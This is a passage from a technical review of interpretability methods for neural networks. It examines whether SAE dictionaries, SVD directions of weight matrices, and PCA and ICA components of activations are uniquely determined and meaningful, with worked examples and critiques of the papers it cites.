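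Even a unique dictionary can leave the strengths undetermined. Take four directions in a plane: $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Then

$$(1.4,\, 1.4) = 1.4\,d_1 + 1.4\,d_2 = d_3 + d_4$$

Both codes are exact and have two active entries, but they would lead to completely different explanations of the same activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs can have the same problem. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that uses all the latents, there is a different encoder that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The theorem guarantees only that such inputs have a non-zero probability, which could be very small.

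Their remedy is to require that the dictionary $D$ roughly preserve the length of a code $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

The example badly violates the inequality, because the difference between the two codes, $(1.4, 1.4, -1, -1)$, has a squared length of 5.92 but $D$ maps it to zero. Classical theory requires the inequality to hold for every possible combination of latents. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that arise from pairs of codes in the data, so it can be measured on a trained SAE. If the inequality holds and each latent occurs with a varied enough set of other latents, the codes are nearly unique.

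Whether a decomposition has only one answer is a separate question from whether a method can find it, a distinction that *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) makes at the outset. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a search that gets stuck. Two features lie along the axes of a plane and almost never occur together. The SAE has two latents, so it could represent both features perfectly. But suppose latent 1 fires for both features with decoder direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and latent 2 never fires. Each feature then has a squared error of $\tfrac12$. Adjusting latent 1's encoder alone or its decoder alone increases the error, and latent 2 gets no gradient because it is off. Training can therefore stay at a total loss of 1, although the best possible loss is zero.

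In another of their synthetic experiments, an SAE reached almost zero loss with directions that matched none of the four true features. The search had succeeded, but more than one set of directions could achieve such a low loss.

### Near-ties

Exact ties are rare in real matrices, but near-ties cause almost as much trouble. Consider the symmetric matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & e \\ e & 3-d \end{pmatrix}$$

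where $e$ is a small error and $d$ is the gap between the eigenvalues when $e = 0$. Without the error, the eigenvectors lie along the axes. To find them with the error, rotate the axes by an angle $\theta$, which changes the off-diagonal entry to $e\cos 2\theta - \tfrac{d}{2}\sin 2\theta$. At the eigenvectors this entry is zero, so

$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\arctan\frac{2e}{d}$$

With an error of $e = 0.01$, the eigenvectors turn by about 0.6 degrees when $d = 1$ and about 32 degrees when $d = 0.01$.

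The Davis–Kahan theorem generalises this to symmetric matrices of any size. In the version that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove, an error matrix $E$ turns the $j$-th eigenvector by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\|E\|}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}$$

Here $\|E\|$ is the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector, and the denominator is the gap to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue of the original matrix. For $d = 1$ the bound on the sine is 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 1.1 degrees, roughly twice the true angle. For $d = 0.01$ the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because a sine never exceeds 1. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a tighter bound for errors that are unrelated to the matrix, but the classical bound can't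 be improved in general.

Yu and colleagues also bound the movement of a whole subspace, and there only the gaps at its edges matter. Add a third eigenvalue of 1 to the near-tied pair, so that the eigenvalues are 3, 2.99 and 1. The gap below the pair is 1.99, so an error of size 0.01 can tilt the plane of the first two eigenvectors by at most 0.8 degrees or so. The eigenvectors can swing by 32 degrees within that plane while the plane barely moves. (For singular vectors the theorem is similar, with gaps between squared singular values.)

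So a subspace can be stable even when the individual directions in it are not. Gerasimov and colleagues' shared subspaces look like a similar case, although this theorem doesn't cover SAEs. In PCA on a layer with hundreds of dimensions, many neighbouring variances are likely to be close, and a new sample of text could rotate those components substantially. Anyone naming a single component should therefore first check the gap between its variance and those of its neighbours.

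### Different weights, same function

Even if a matrix has only one decomposition, that decomposition may not be canonical for the network, because different weights can compute exactly the same function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) defines a universal parameter symmetry as an invertible change to the weights that preserves the network's output for every input, whatever the original weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) surveys many of these symmetries. If a decomposition changes under one of them, the part that changes depends on which of the equivalent weights the network has, so it can't be evidence about the function. It may still be evidence about training.

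Reordering hidden neurons is the mildest way to change a network's weights without changing its output. An MLP that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, gives the same output if a permutation matrix $P$ changes its weights to $PW_1$ and $W_2P^T$ and its bias to $Pb_1$. If $W_1 = USV^T$, then $PW_1 = (PU)SV^T$. The singular values and input directions stay the same, and the output directions have the same entries in a new order, which doesn't matter because the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

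Attention heads allow far more freedom. A head reads a token's vector through a value matrix $W_V$ and writes the result to the residual stream through an output matrix $W_O$. In between it averages over tokens, but it never mixes the entries of a value vector. As a result, one can insert any invertible matrix:

$$W_OW_V = (W_OR)(R^{-1}W_V)$$

This is the same rotation problem, but inside the network. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses this freedom to make language models easier to compress, with a different matrix for each head.

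Suppose $W_V$ is the identity and $W_O$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. A diagonal $R$ with entries 1 and $\tfrac13$ changes $W_V$ into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 3. The strongest direction of $W_V$ is now the second axis, while that of the product is still the first. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states the general result that the attention output identifies only the product. Gentile and colleagues were therefore right to decompose the product rather than either factor.

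The PCA components of the value vectors would also change, because $R^{-1}$ stretches the vectors. In theory ICA would still recover the same sources, because only the mixing matrix changes, from $A$ to $R^{-1}A$. Rescaling each vector to length one before the fit, as Liu and Han do with other activations, would break this invariance.

Query and key matrices, which determine how much one token attends to another, have a similar freedom, but newer designs restrict it. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so any inserted matrix must be compatible with these rotations. Many also share keys among the heads in each group. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $HD^2$ free parameters for $H$ ordinary heads of dimension $D$, and $GD$ for $G$ groups with rotary embeddings. For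 32 heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups, the count drops from 524,288 to 1,024 per layer.

### Gated MLPs and normalisation

Many recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two signals entry by entry:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x)\right]$$

Multiplying row $i$ of $W_{\text{up}}$ by any non-zero number $c$ and dividing column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. The gate can't be rescaled this way, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes, because it uses SiLU, the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ from Golden's method. Doubling the input of SiLU doesn't double its output. For example, $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) \approx 1.76$ and $\mathrm{SiLU}(4) \approx 3.93$.

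This rescaling can change the SVD of $W_{\text{down}}$ considerably. Let $W_{\text{down}}$ be the matrix from the hand calculation earlier, and divide its first column by 5:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values change from 6.71 and 2.24 to about 5.06 and 0.59, and the top output direction turns from 72 to 89 degrees above the first axis. Other positive values of $c$ can put it anywhere strictly between 53 and 90 degrees. The network computes the same function for every positive $c$, even though this direction lies in the residual stream, where a researcher would look for a concept.

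Such rewritings also occur in practice. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the code for AWQ, a method for storing weights in fewer bits, moves scales into the up-projection of gated MLPs. Two copies of one model could then have different singular directions even before the weights are rounded.

This objection doesn't apply to the published SVDs of GPT-2's MLP weights, because GPT-2's MLPs have no gate and use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that doesn't permit exact rescaling. It does apply to plain ReLU MLPs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the rescaling for these MLPs, which multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number.

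One could make the result invariant to the rescaling by fixing a convention, such as scaling every column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to length one before taking the SVD. But scaling the rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ instead would be just as reasonable and would generally give different directions.

Normalisation has a more natural convention, which is to fold its learned gains into the weights before decomposing them. Many models apply RMSNorm before each attention or MLP block. It divides the residual vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) shows that one can move the gains $\gamma$ into the matrix that reads the result, replacing $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ and every gain with 1. This leaves the function unchanged but generally changes the SVD of $W$. It also affects the product $W_OW_V$, since $W_V$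 reads from the normalised stream. Folding the gains in first removes the ambiguity, because only the combined matrix acts on the normalised vector.

After that step, one can also rotate the whole residual stream. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes how the weights change with the coordinates. Weights that read from the stream change on their input side, and weights that write to it change on their output side. Rotation leaves the model's output unchanged because it preserves the length that RMSNorm divides by, and singular directions and principal components rotate along with the stream. Stretching the stream would generally change the output, so right angles are meaningful there but not inside an attention head or among the hidden neurons of a gated MLP. This is a good reason to prefer the SVD of a matrix that maps the residual stream back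 to itself.

Gradients with respect to weights are even less reliable under rescaling. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that if each component has two factors, one of which can be multiplied by a number while the other is divided by it, then choosing that number separately for each component can produce any ranking of the components by raw gradient size without changing the function. Golden's frozen derivative doesn't have this problem because it is taken with respect to the input, and the frozen factors keep the same values after each of these changes.

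Methods that work on residual-stream activations pass all four tests in the table because none of the changes alters those activations. An SAE trained on the residual stream passes for the same reason, so passing them isn't an advantage of training-free methods over trained ones. The results in the table hold for exact arithmetic, a fixed dataset and no ties, ignoring sign flips. "Reordered" means the parts are the same but their entries come in a different order.

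| Output | Reorder hidden neurons | Insert $R$ between value and output weights | Rescale up- and down-projections | Fold in normalisation gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of $W_V$ | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| SVD of $W_OW_V$ | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| SVD of $W_{\text{up}}$ | Reordered | Same | Changes | Changes |
| SVD of $W_{\text{down}}$ | Reordered | Same | Changes | Same |
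| PCA of hidden activations in a gated MLP | Reordered | Same | Changes | Same |
| ICA sources of those activations, in theory | Same | Same | Same up to scale | Same |
| PCA, ICA or greedy dictionary on the residual stream | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Frozen derivative for one prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same |

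## What does factoring the weights reveal?

An attention head's value-output product $W_OW_V$ is a good matrix to factor because it maps the residual stream back to itself, and its SVD doesn't depend on how the product is split between $W_O$ and $W_V$. But the resulting directions may not mean anything to a person, and the network may not compute with them.

### From a matrix to a list of words

When a matrix $W$ acts on a token's vector $x$, its SVD turns the result into a sum:

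$$Wx = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

Each term works like a small rule, in which the head detects $v_i$ in a token and writes $u_i$ to the tokens that attend to it. If the product is the matrix from the earlier hand calculation and $x = (2,1)$, the stronger rule writes $(4.5, 13.5)$ and the weaker one writes $(1.5, -0.5)$, which add up to $Wx = (6, 13)$.

The next step is to translate $u_i$ into words. A language model scores each token $t$ by taking the dot product of the final residual vector with a vector $w_t$. The head writes to the same residual stream, so we can score $u_i$ the same way and list the tokens with the highest $w_t \cdot u_i$. In the example, let the vectors for "fire", "ice" and "dog" be $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The stronger output direction, $(1,3)$ scaled to length one, then gives them scores of 0.95, −0.95 and 0.32. The head makes "fire" more likely if $v_1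 \cdot x$ is positive and "ice" more likely if it is negative, so the lowest-scoring tokens can be as informative as the highest-scoring ones.

In an MLP, we can translate only the side of each matrix that connects to the residual stream. We can therefore translate what the input matrix detects in the stream and what the output matrix writes to it. The other side of each matrix connects to the hidden neurons.

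Beren Millidge and Sid Black introduced this way of reading transformer weights in 2022, using the GPT-2 models. Many of the lists from late layers have an obvious theme. One head in layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium has a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other, and further directions for rain and for dogs. Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the input matrix of each of the 24 MLPs, and accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. The share of accepted directions rose with depth. Part of this rise is expected, because the translation ignores what later layers do with the vector.

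Millidge and Black also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found themes in about 70–80% of them. The human labels showed fewer themes among the weaker directions but GPT-3's did not, which they call a major inconsistency. GPT-3 also tended to invent themes, so they added a second prompt to check its answers.

As a control, they applied the same procedure to random matrices and found no themes. This shows that the trained weights have structure, but not that the singular directions are the right way to divide that structure. A head in GPT-2 Medium writes into a space of only 64 dimensions. If that space is mostly about weather and animals, many directions in it might produce a coherent list. A stricter control would rotate the singular vectors at random within the head's own output space and label those too. This would be especially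 useful because some singular values are nearly equal, which leaves their individual directions poorly determined.

Editing the weights provides a more direct test. Subtracting $s_i u_i v_i^T$ from a weight matrix deletes one rule and leaves the others unchanged. When Millidge and Black deleted the fire rule, the probability of "fire" fell substantially on a prompt where that word was expected. Deleting the ice rule raised the probability of "fire". However, deleting one rule from one head rarely changed the whole model's behavior.

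### Detectors and effectors in MLPs

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, applies the same idea in a method called Native Network Anatomy. It splits each MLP matrix into "detector-effector units", each of which pairs a singular vector that detects a pattern with one that carries the output. Subspace Contribution Analysis then measures individual units' direct contributions to a prediction. Xue and Andrzejak report that on GPT-2 models the method finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network.

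The SVD makes direct contributions easy to calculate, at least for the output matrix. If $h$ is the list of hidden neuron activations, rule $i$ adds

$$s_i\,(v_i\cdot h)\,(w_t\cdot u_i)$$

to the score of token $t$, before the final normalisation. Summed over all the rules, this equals the MLP's whole direct contribution, apart from its bias. Such exactness sounds like evidence for the units, but any complete set of perpendicular directions $q_i$ among the hidden neurons gives a sum that is just as exact, because $Wh = \sum_i (q_i\cdot h)\,Wq_i$. The case for singular directions has to rest on something else, such as needing fewer of them to explain a prediction.

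### Several concepts per direction

A list of the words nearest to a direction can miss part of its meaning. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a direction for "a red apple". If the available concepts include "red" and "apple" but not the combination, the nearest match captures only one of them. Their method for CLIP, SITH, therefore describes each singular vector with several phrases at once.

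It first folds the normalisation gains into the weights and takes the SVD of each head's value-output product. It then maps each singular vector into the space that CLIP shares between images and text, where any phrase has a vector of its own. A greedy search picks the phrase that best matches the singular vector, fits non-negative coefficients to the phrases it has picked so far, subtracts the fit, and repeats the process on the remainder $r$. Gentile and colleagues add a term for coherence, so that a candidate phrase with vector $g$ has the score

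$$r\cdot g + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{g'\in S} g\cdot g'$$

where $S$ is the set of phrases already picked.

They applied this to the last four layers of a large CLIP model, which have 64 heads with 64 directions each. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and five phrases per direction, the explanation of one head's strongest direction includes "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Another head's strongest direction gets "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

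These are impressively coherent, but the search favors phrases similar to those it has already picked. Suppose it has picked "pink red", and the remainder matches "telephone" at 0.30 and "scarlet" at 0.20. If their similarities to "pink red" are 0.1 and 0.8, their scores are 0.33 and 0.44, so the search picks "scarlet" although "telephone" explains more of the remainder. A direction that mixes two concepts could therefore look like it represents only one. Gentile and colleagues do check both how faithfully the phrases rebuild the vector and how interpretable they are, and they compare their search with a version that has no coherence term.

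Gentile and colleagues report that increasing or decreasing individual singular values makes CLIP less sensitive to spurious correlations and improves its classification without retraining. These edits are better evidence because they don't depend on the phrases sounding right.

### Which directions does a task need?

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, started from a task instead of a list of words. They decomposed every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 Small, including the query-key products that determine attention, and asked which singular directions the model needs to give its usual answers. They included the biases by appending a constant 1 to each input, which lets the weight matrix absorb them.

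Each direction gets a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1. For value-output and MLP matrices, the model then computes

$$\sum_i s_i\,\bigl(v_i\cdot[m_i x + (1-m_i)x']\bigr)\,u_i$$

where $x'$ is the activation from a slightly changed prompt that has a different answer. A direction with a mask of 0 still carries a plausible value, but no information about the right answer. (In query-key products, the mask simply shrinks the direction.) Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while making the masks small.

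The method gets its directions from the SVD without training, but it uses training to select among them, so the starting values and the order of the data could affect which ones it keeps.

Ahmad and colleagues used three standard tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". In the greater-than task, it must give a number larger than an earlier one in the prompt, and in the pronoun task, it must choose "he" or "she". KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's, with 0 meaning no difference.

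| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is strong. The greater-than result is much weaker than the paper's phrase "minimal impact" suggests, although exact match is a harsh test for a task with many correct answers. The surviving set is also larger than the percentages make it sound, since GPT-2 Small has about 37,000 singular directions by this count, and 9% of them is over 3,000.

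The best-studied head is head 6 in layer 9, which earlier work identified as copying names. Its seventh direction separates names from actions, with an average value of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words like "went" and "gave". Its 28th direction responds to names, sometimes more strongly to the first mention than to later ones. So one head seems to have several functions, along directions found without additional training.

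To test cause and effect, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the values along gender-related directions with the averages for the opposite gender, and the model switched pronouns. But the near-complete reversals came when they also multiplied the singular values, by 20 in one set of results. Such a strong intervention shows that these directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them at their normal strength.

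Ahmad and colleagues compared their selection with the strongest singular directions and with a random selection, but here too a comparison with a different set of directions is missing. A useful test would be to rotate each head's singular vectors, train new masks, and see whether the model needs more directions than before. If it didn't, the sparsity would come mostly from the masks and the task, not the SVD.

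### Cutting the matrix into tiles

A single SVD may be too coarse for a matrix with thousands of columns. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) split the columns into blocks, or tiles, and take the SVD of each block. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer open model from Google, using 16,384 tokens from Wikipedia articles.

In an MLP's output matrix, each column is what one hidden neuron writes to the residual stream. The default tile covers 512 of the 9,216 neurons and contributes its two strongest directions, for a total of 36. Manvi and Tajreen score each output direction $u$ by how much of the MLP's output $y$ lies along it, compared with a random direction $z$:

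$$L(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y\cdot u)^2}{\|y\|^2}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y\cdot z)^2}{\|y\|^2}\right]$$

In layer 6, the average score was 0.107 for the tiled directions and 0.016 for an equal number from the whole-matrix SVD. The comparison favours tiling, so this sixfold difference doesn't show a sixfold improvement. Directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 1, and the average over 36 of them can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different tiles can overlap, so the same output can be counted more than once. The shares of the 36 tiled directions add up to about 3.9, so many of the tiles must have found much the same direction.

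In the extreme case where an MLP always writes along one line, a perfect SVD would find that line once and average 0.028, while a tiling that found it 36 times would average 1. A fairer measure would be how much of the output each set of directions can rebuild jointly. Manvi and Tajreen measure joint coverage for tiles, but they compare it with random directions, not with the whole-matrix SVD.

Tiles also depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Take four neurons whose columns are

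$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or, reordered,}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With two columns per tile and one direction per tile, the first column order gives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, while the second gives $(1,0)$ twice and misses $(0,1)$. The SVD of the whole matrix gives both directions in either order. Tiling is therefore repeatable but not canonical, since its directions depend on the column order, and it loses one of the SVD's main advantages.

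The paper's main claim is that all 182 combinations of layer and matrix (26 layers with seven matrices each) passed its tests. This result is weaker than it seems because the program searches over tile sizes and keeps the best trial that passes. Also, the raw weights failed for two of the seven matrices, so Manvi and Tajreen substituted matrices they had adjusted using the data. These substitutes account for 52 of the passes.

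Only the two matrices that write to the residual stream were causally tested, and the first six layers were exempt, which leaves 40 combinations of matrix and layer. The test adds $u$ to the residual stream and compares the change in token scores with the scores $w_t \cdot u$. A rank correlation of 0.05 is enough to pass, and so is an overlap of 0.05 between the two lists of top 20 tokens, which requires only two shared tokens. Agreement was much higher in the last layer, where the correlation for the MLP reached 0.91. But only a normalisation and the final scoring step come after that MLP, so almost any direction should do well there, whether or not it came from an SVD.

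### Why should concepts be perpendicular?

The main objection to all these methods is that nothing forces a network to compute along perpendicular directions. Suppose a head copies two concepts. It reads them along perpendicular directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ and writes them along $c_1$ and $c_2$, which are 60 degrees apart:

$$M = c_1a_1^T + c_2a_2^T$$

The SVD returns the output directions $c_1 + c_2$ and $c_1 - c_2$, scaled to length one, so each mixes the two concepts equally. If the head copies the first concept five times as strongly as the second, the top output direction closely matches the dominant concept, at only about 1 degree from $c_1$. But the other direction must be perpendicular to the top one, which puts it about 31 degrees away from $c_2$.

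Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match meaningful parts of the computation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) try to supply one for attention in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. A head's attention score for a query token $r$ and a key token $s$ is $r^T\Omega s$, where $\Omega$ is the query-key product, so the SVD of $\Omega$ splits the score into terms $s_i(r\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot s)$. If a head responds to one feature in the query and another in the key, the hope is that $u_i$ and $v_i$ are those two features.

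Franco and colleagues tested this by extending the toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The original model learns to store features in fewer dimensions than there are features and then recover them. The extended model also has to learn an attention head. Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions arranged themselves in opposite pairs. The researchers then trained the model with a head that should attend whenever feature 0 was in the query and feature 1 was in the key. The head's top singular vectors aligned with those two features, and both features became perpendicular to all the others. This also worked with 20 pairs of features among 100 in 50 dimensions.

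Franco and colleagues attribute this to two losses acting together. The attention loss pulls the singular vectors towards the features that matter most to the head, while the reconstruction loss penalises overlap, so the features move apart until they are perpendicular. In training, the singular vectors tended to move first and the features followed. They also prove that alignment is exact for a single pair of features if all the features are spread evenly in every direction and stay fixed, and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

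The objection doesn't rule out using the SVD, since training can make the important directions perpendicular even when the architecture doesn't require it. But the toy model is a favourable case. Each query feature has exactly one partner. If feature 0 had to match features 1 and 2 equally, one singular vector could cover their sum, and nothing about the SVD would separate them. The target strengths of the 20 pairs also declined steadily from 26 to 7, which prevents ties that would leave the directions undetermined. Franco and colleagues studied heads that detect fewer features than they have dimensions, whereas superposition might lead a real head to detect more.

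The evidence that singular vectors match features in real models is indirect. If they do, only a few terms of the SVD should account for most of a large attention score, and Franco and colleagues report this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia. The pattern could have other causes, such as a head having only a few large singular values. It is also hard to reconcile with Millidge and Black's finding that query-key products gave far less readable word lists than value-output products. They suggest that the query-key matrices deal with syntax, which a list of words wouldn't show.

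None of this applies directly to MLPs, because their nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two rules in an MLP's input matrix send $+2$ and $-3$ to the same neuron. With a ReLU, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, but the rules alone would produce outputs of 2 and 0. Their effects don't add, so treating them as separate steps in a computation is misleading. This may be partly why Sharkey and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have made little progress in understanding how parameters and nonlinearities compute.

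Individual neurons avoid this problem, and they may be a better unit than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and built a method for tracing circuits on them. Neurons also need no training, and reordering them changes nothing important. They can still be polysemantic, but a singular direction in the same space combines thousands of neurons, and researchers have yet to show an advantage that makes up for this.

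### Strong directions and important ones

The SVD also ranks its directions by strength, and many analyses look only at the top few, but the strongest direction is often the least specific. In the heads Millidge and Black studied, it usually corresponded to the most common words. In the name-copying head Ahmad and colleagues studied, it responds to whichever token comes first in the prompt. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) applied the method to the layers of image classifiers, and Davis Brown reports that the top direction in one of them, VGG-16, tended to encode a fur or hair texture that many classes share.

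Weak directions can also be essential. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained small transformers to do three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97. Xu then took the SVD of each internal matrix's change since the start of training and kept only the strongest directions, in all the matrices at once. Keeping 50 directions per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared size of the change, but accuracy stayed at chance. It recovered only with about 80 to 100 directions.

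This failure was much worse in some models than in others. With 64 directions per matrix, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, and was generally lower when training had penalised large weights more heavily. The paper's introduction gives about 1% for this case, which doesn't match its detailed results. Errors in many matrices could also compound, and small errors may matter more in exact arithmetic than in ordinary text. Xu notes that language models may have quite different weights.

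Xu's result seems to conflict with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that a task can do without more than 90% of the directions, but the experiments differ in important ways. Xu removed the weak part of each change completely, while Ahmad and colleagues mostly replaced a direction's input with a realistic one from another prompt. They also selected directions according to the task, and when they kept the strongest ones instead, the model's predictions were much further from the original. Both results are evidence against ranking directions by strength, even if they suggest different numbers of important directions.

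There is a simple reason why that ranking goes wrong. The average squared size of what rule $i$ writes is

$$s_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i\cdot x)^2\right]$$

and the SVD of the weights supplies only the first factor. A rule with strength 10 whose input is typically 0.1 writes a vector of length 1, while a rule with strength 2 and a typical input of 3 writes one of length 6. Ranking by strength would be correct if activations varied equally in every direction. They don't, and measuring how they vary requires running the network on data.

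## What can be found in activations without training a network?

PCA measures how much activations vary along each direction, which can't be determined from the weights alone. This variance doesn't by itself identify concepts, because it depends on how often a feature occurs as well as how strong it is.

### Why variance is a poor guide

Suppose the reading along one direction is 5 on the 1% of tokens that concern rivers and 0 on all others. Its variance is $25 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$, or about 0.25. Another direction mixes hundreds of weak features, and its readings form a bell curve with a variance of 1. PCA ranks this uninterpretable mixture above the river direction because its variance is larger. A few huge activations can distort the ranking even more, since a reading of 300 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest gives a variance of about 9. Liu and Han point out that transformers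 produce such outliers.

PCA also does badly on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts. AxBench measures each method's AUROC, the probability that the method scores a text containing a concept higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the results Rumbelow lists for one layer of the chat model Gemma-2-2B-it, PCA reaches 0.712, even though its directions came from texts labelled as containing the concept. A classifier that only counts words reaches 0.931.

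### How ICA finds directions

The river direction stands out in the shape of its distribution, which has a large spike at zero and a small group of high values. Excess kurtosis measures this kind of shape:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(r-\bar r)^2]\right)^2} - 3$$

where $r$ is the reading along a direction and $\bar r$ is its mean. A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0, and the river direction has about 95. Random directions in a language model's activations are close to Gaussian, probably because each one adds up many features. ICA therefore looks for the directions that are least Gaussian.

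The first of the procedure's three steps subtracts the mean activation. The second, whitening, runs PCA and divides the coordinate along each principal component by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so the mixture no longer has a higher variance than the river direction.

The last step is to find a rotation. FastICA starts with random unit vectors $w$ and measures how far the average of $\log\cosh(w\cdot z)$ is from its value for a Gaussian, where $z$ is a whitened activation. To move each vector towards an extreme value of that average, it repeats the update

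$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[z\,g(w\cdot z)] - \mathbb{E}[g'(w\cdot z)]\,w$$

and rescales $w$ to length one. Here $g$ is the derivative of $\log\cosh$, which is $\tanh$. Without a further constraint, several vectors could end up in the same place. The parallel version, which Liu and Han use, therefore stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$ and makes them perpendicular after every update by replacing $W$ with $(WW^T)^{-1/2}W$.

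FastICA also works with $g(u) = u^3$, which is easier to follow by hand. The two coin flips from earlier give the points $(\pm1, \pm1)$, which are already centred and white. Multiplying out the averages shows that the update turns $(w_1, w_2)$ into $-2(w_1^3, w_2^3)$, so each step cubes the ratio $w_2/w_1$. If the vector starts at $(0.8, 0.6)$, the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and then 0.0004, so after three steps the vector lies almost exactly on the first axis.

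If $w_2$ had been larger than $w_1$, the vector would have ended up on the second axis, and from exactly 45 degrees it would never have moved. Apart from that case, the random start here affects only the order and signs of the sources, which is consistent with ICA's uniqueness theorem. Real activations may not be mixtures of independent sources, in which case different starts could lead to different directions.

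### Getting ICA to converge

FastICA normally stops when every direction has almost stopped moving. With 768 directions, a single one that keeps oscillating is enough to make the whole layer fail. The pipeline in *ICA Lens* changes three things:

- It rescales each activation to length one before the fit, which limits the influence of outliers.
- If the strict test fails, it accepts a layer when 95% of the directions have settled, and flags the rest as unstable.
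- If a layer fails that test too, it halves the number of directions and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

With one million activations per layer, rescaling raised the number of accepted GPT-2 Small layers from 2 to 8 of 12, and relaxing the test added two more. Relaxing the test seems reasonable for exploration, as long as nobody relies on the flagged directions.

Convergence isn't evidence that the directions are real, though. With the same settings, Liu and Han accepted 9 layers from 1,000 activations, 5 from 3,000, 6 from 10,000 and 9 from 100,000. With 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, it's easy to fit the quirks of individual tokens, so we can probably learn little about the model from the 9 layers found at that size.

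Halving the number of directions also has a drawback. Standard FastICA programs do it by keeping only the principal components with the most variance. If *ICA Lens* does the same, what it can find in the most difficult layers again depends on variance.

### Are the components readable?

Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base). People tried to label the side of each component, positive or negative, that had the strongest reading. They labeled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, responds mainly to particular words, and another 33 respond to short phrases. Others respond to a text's subject or depend on something much earlier in the document.

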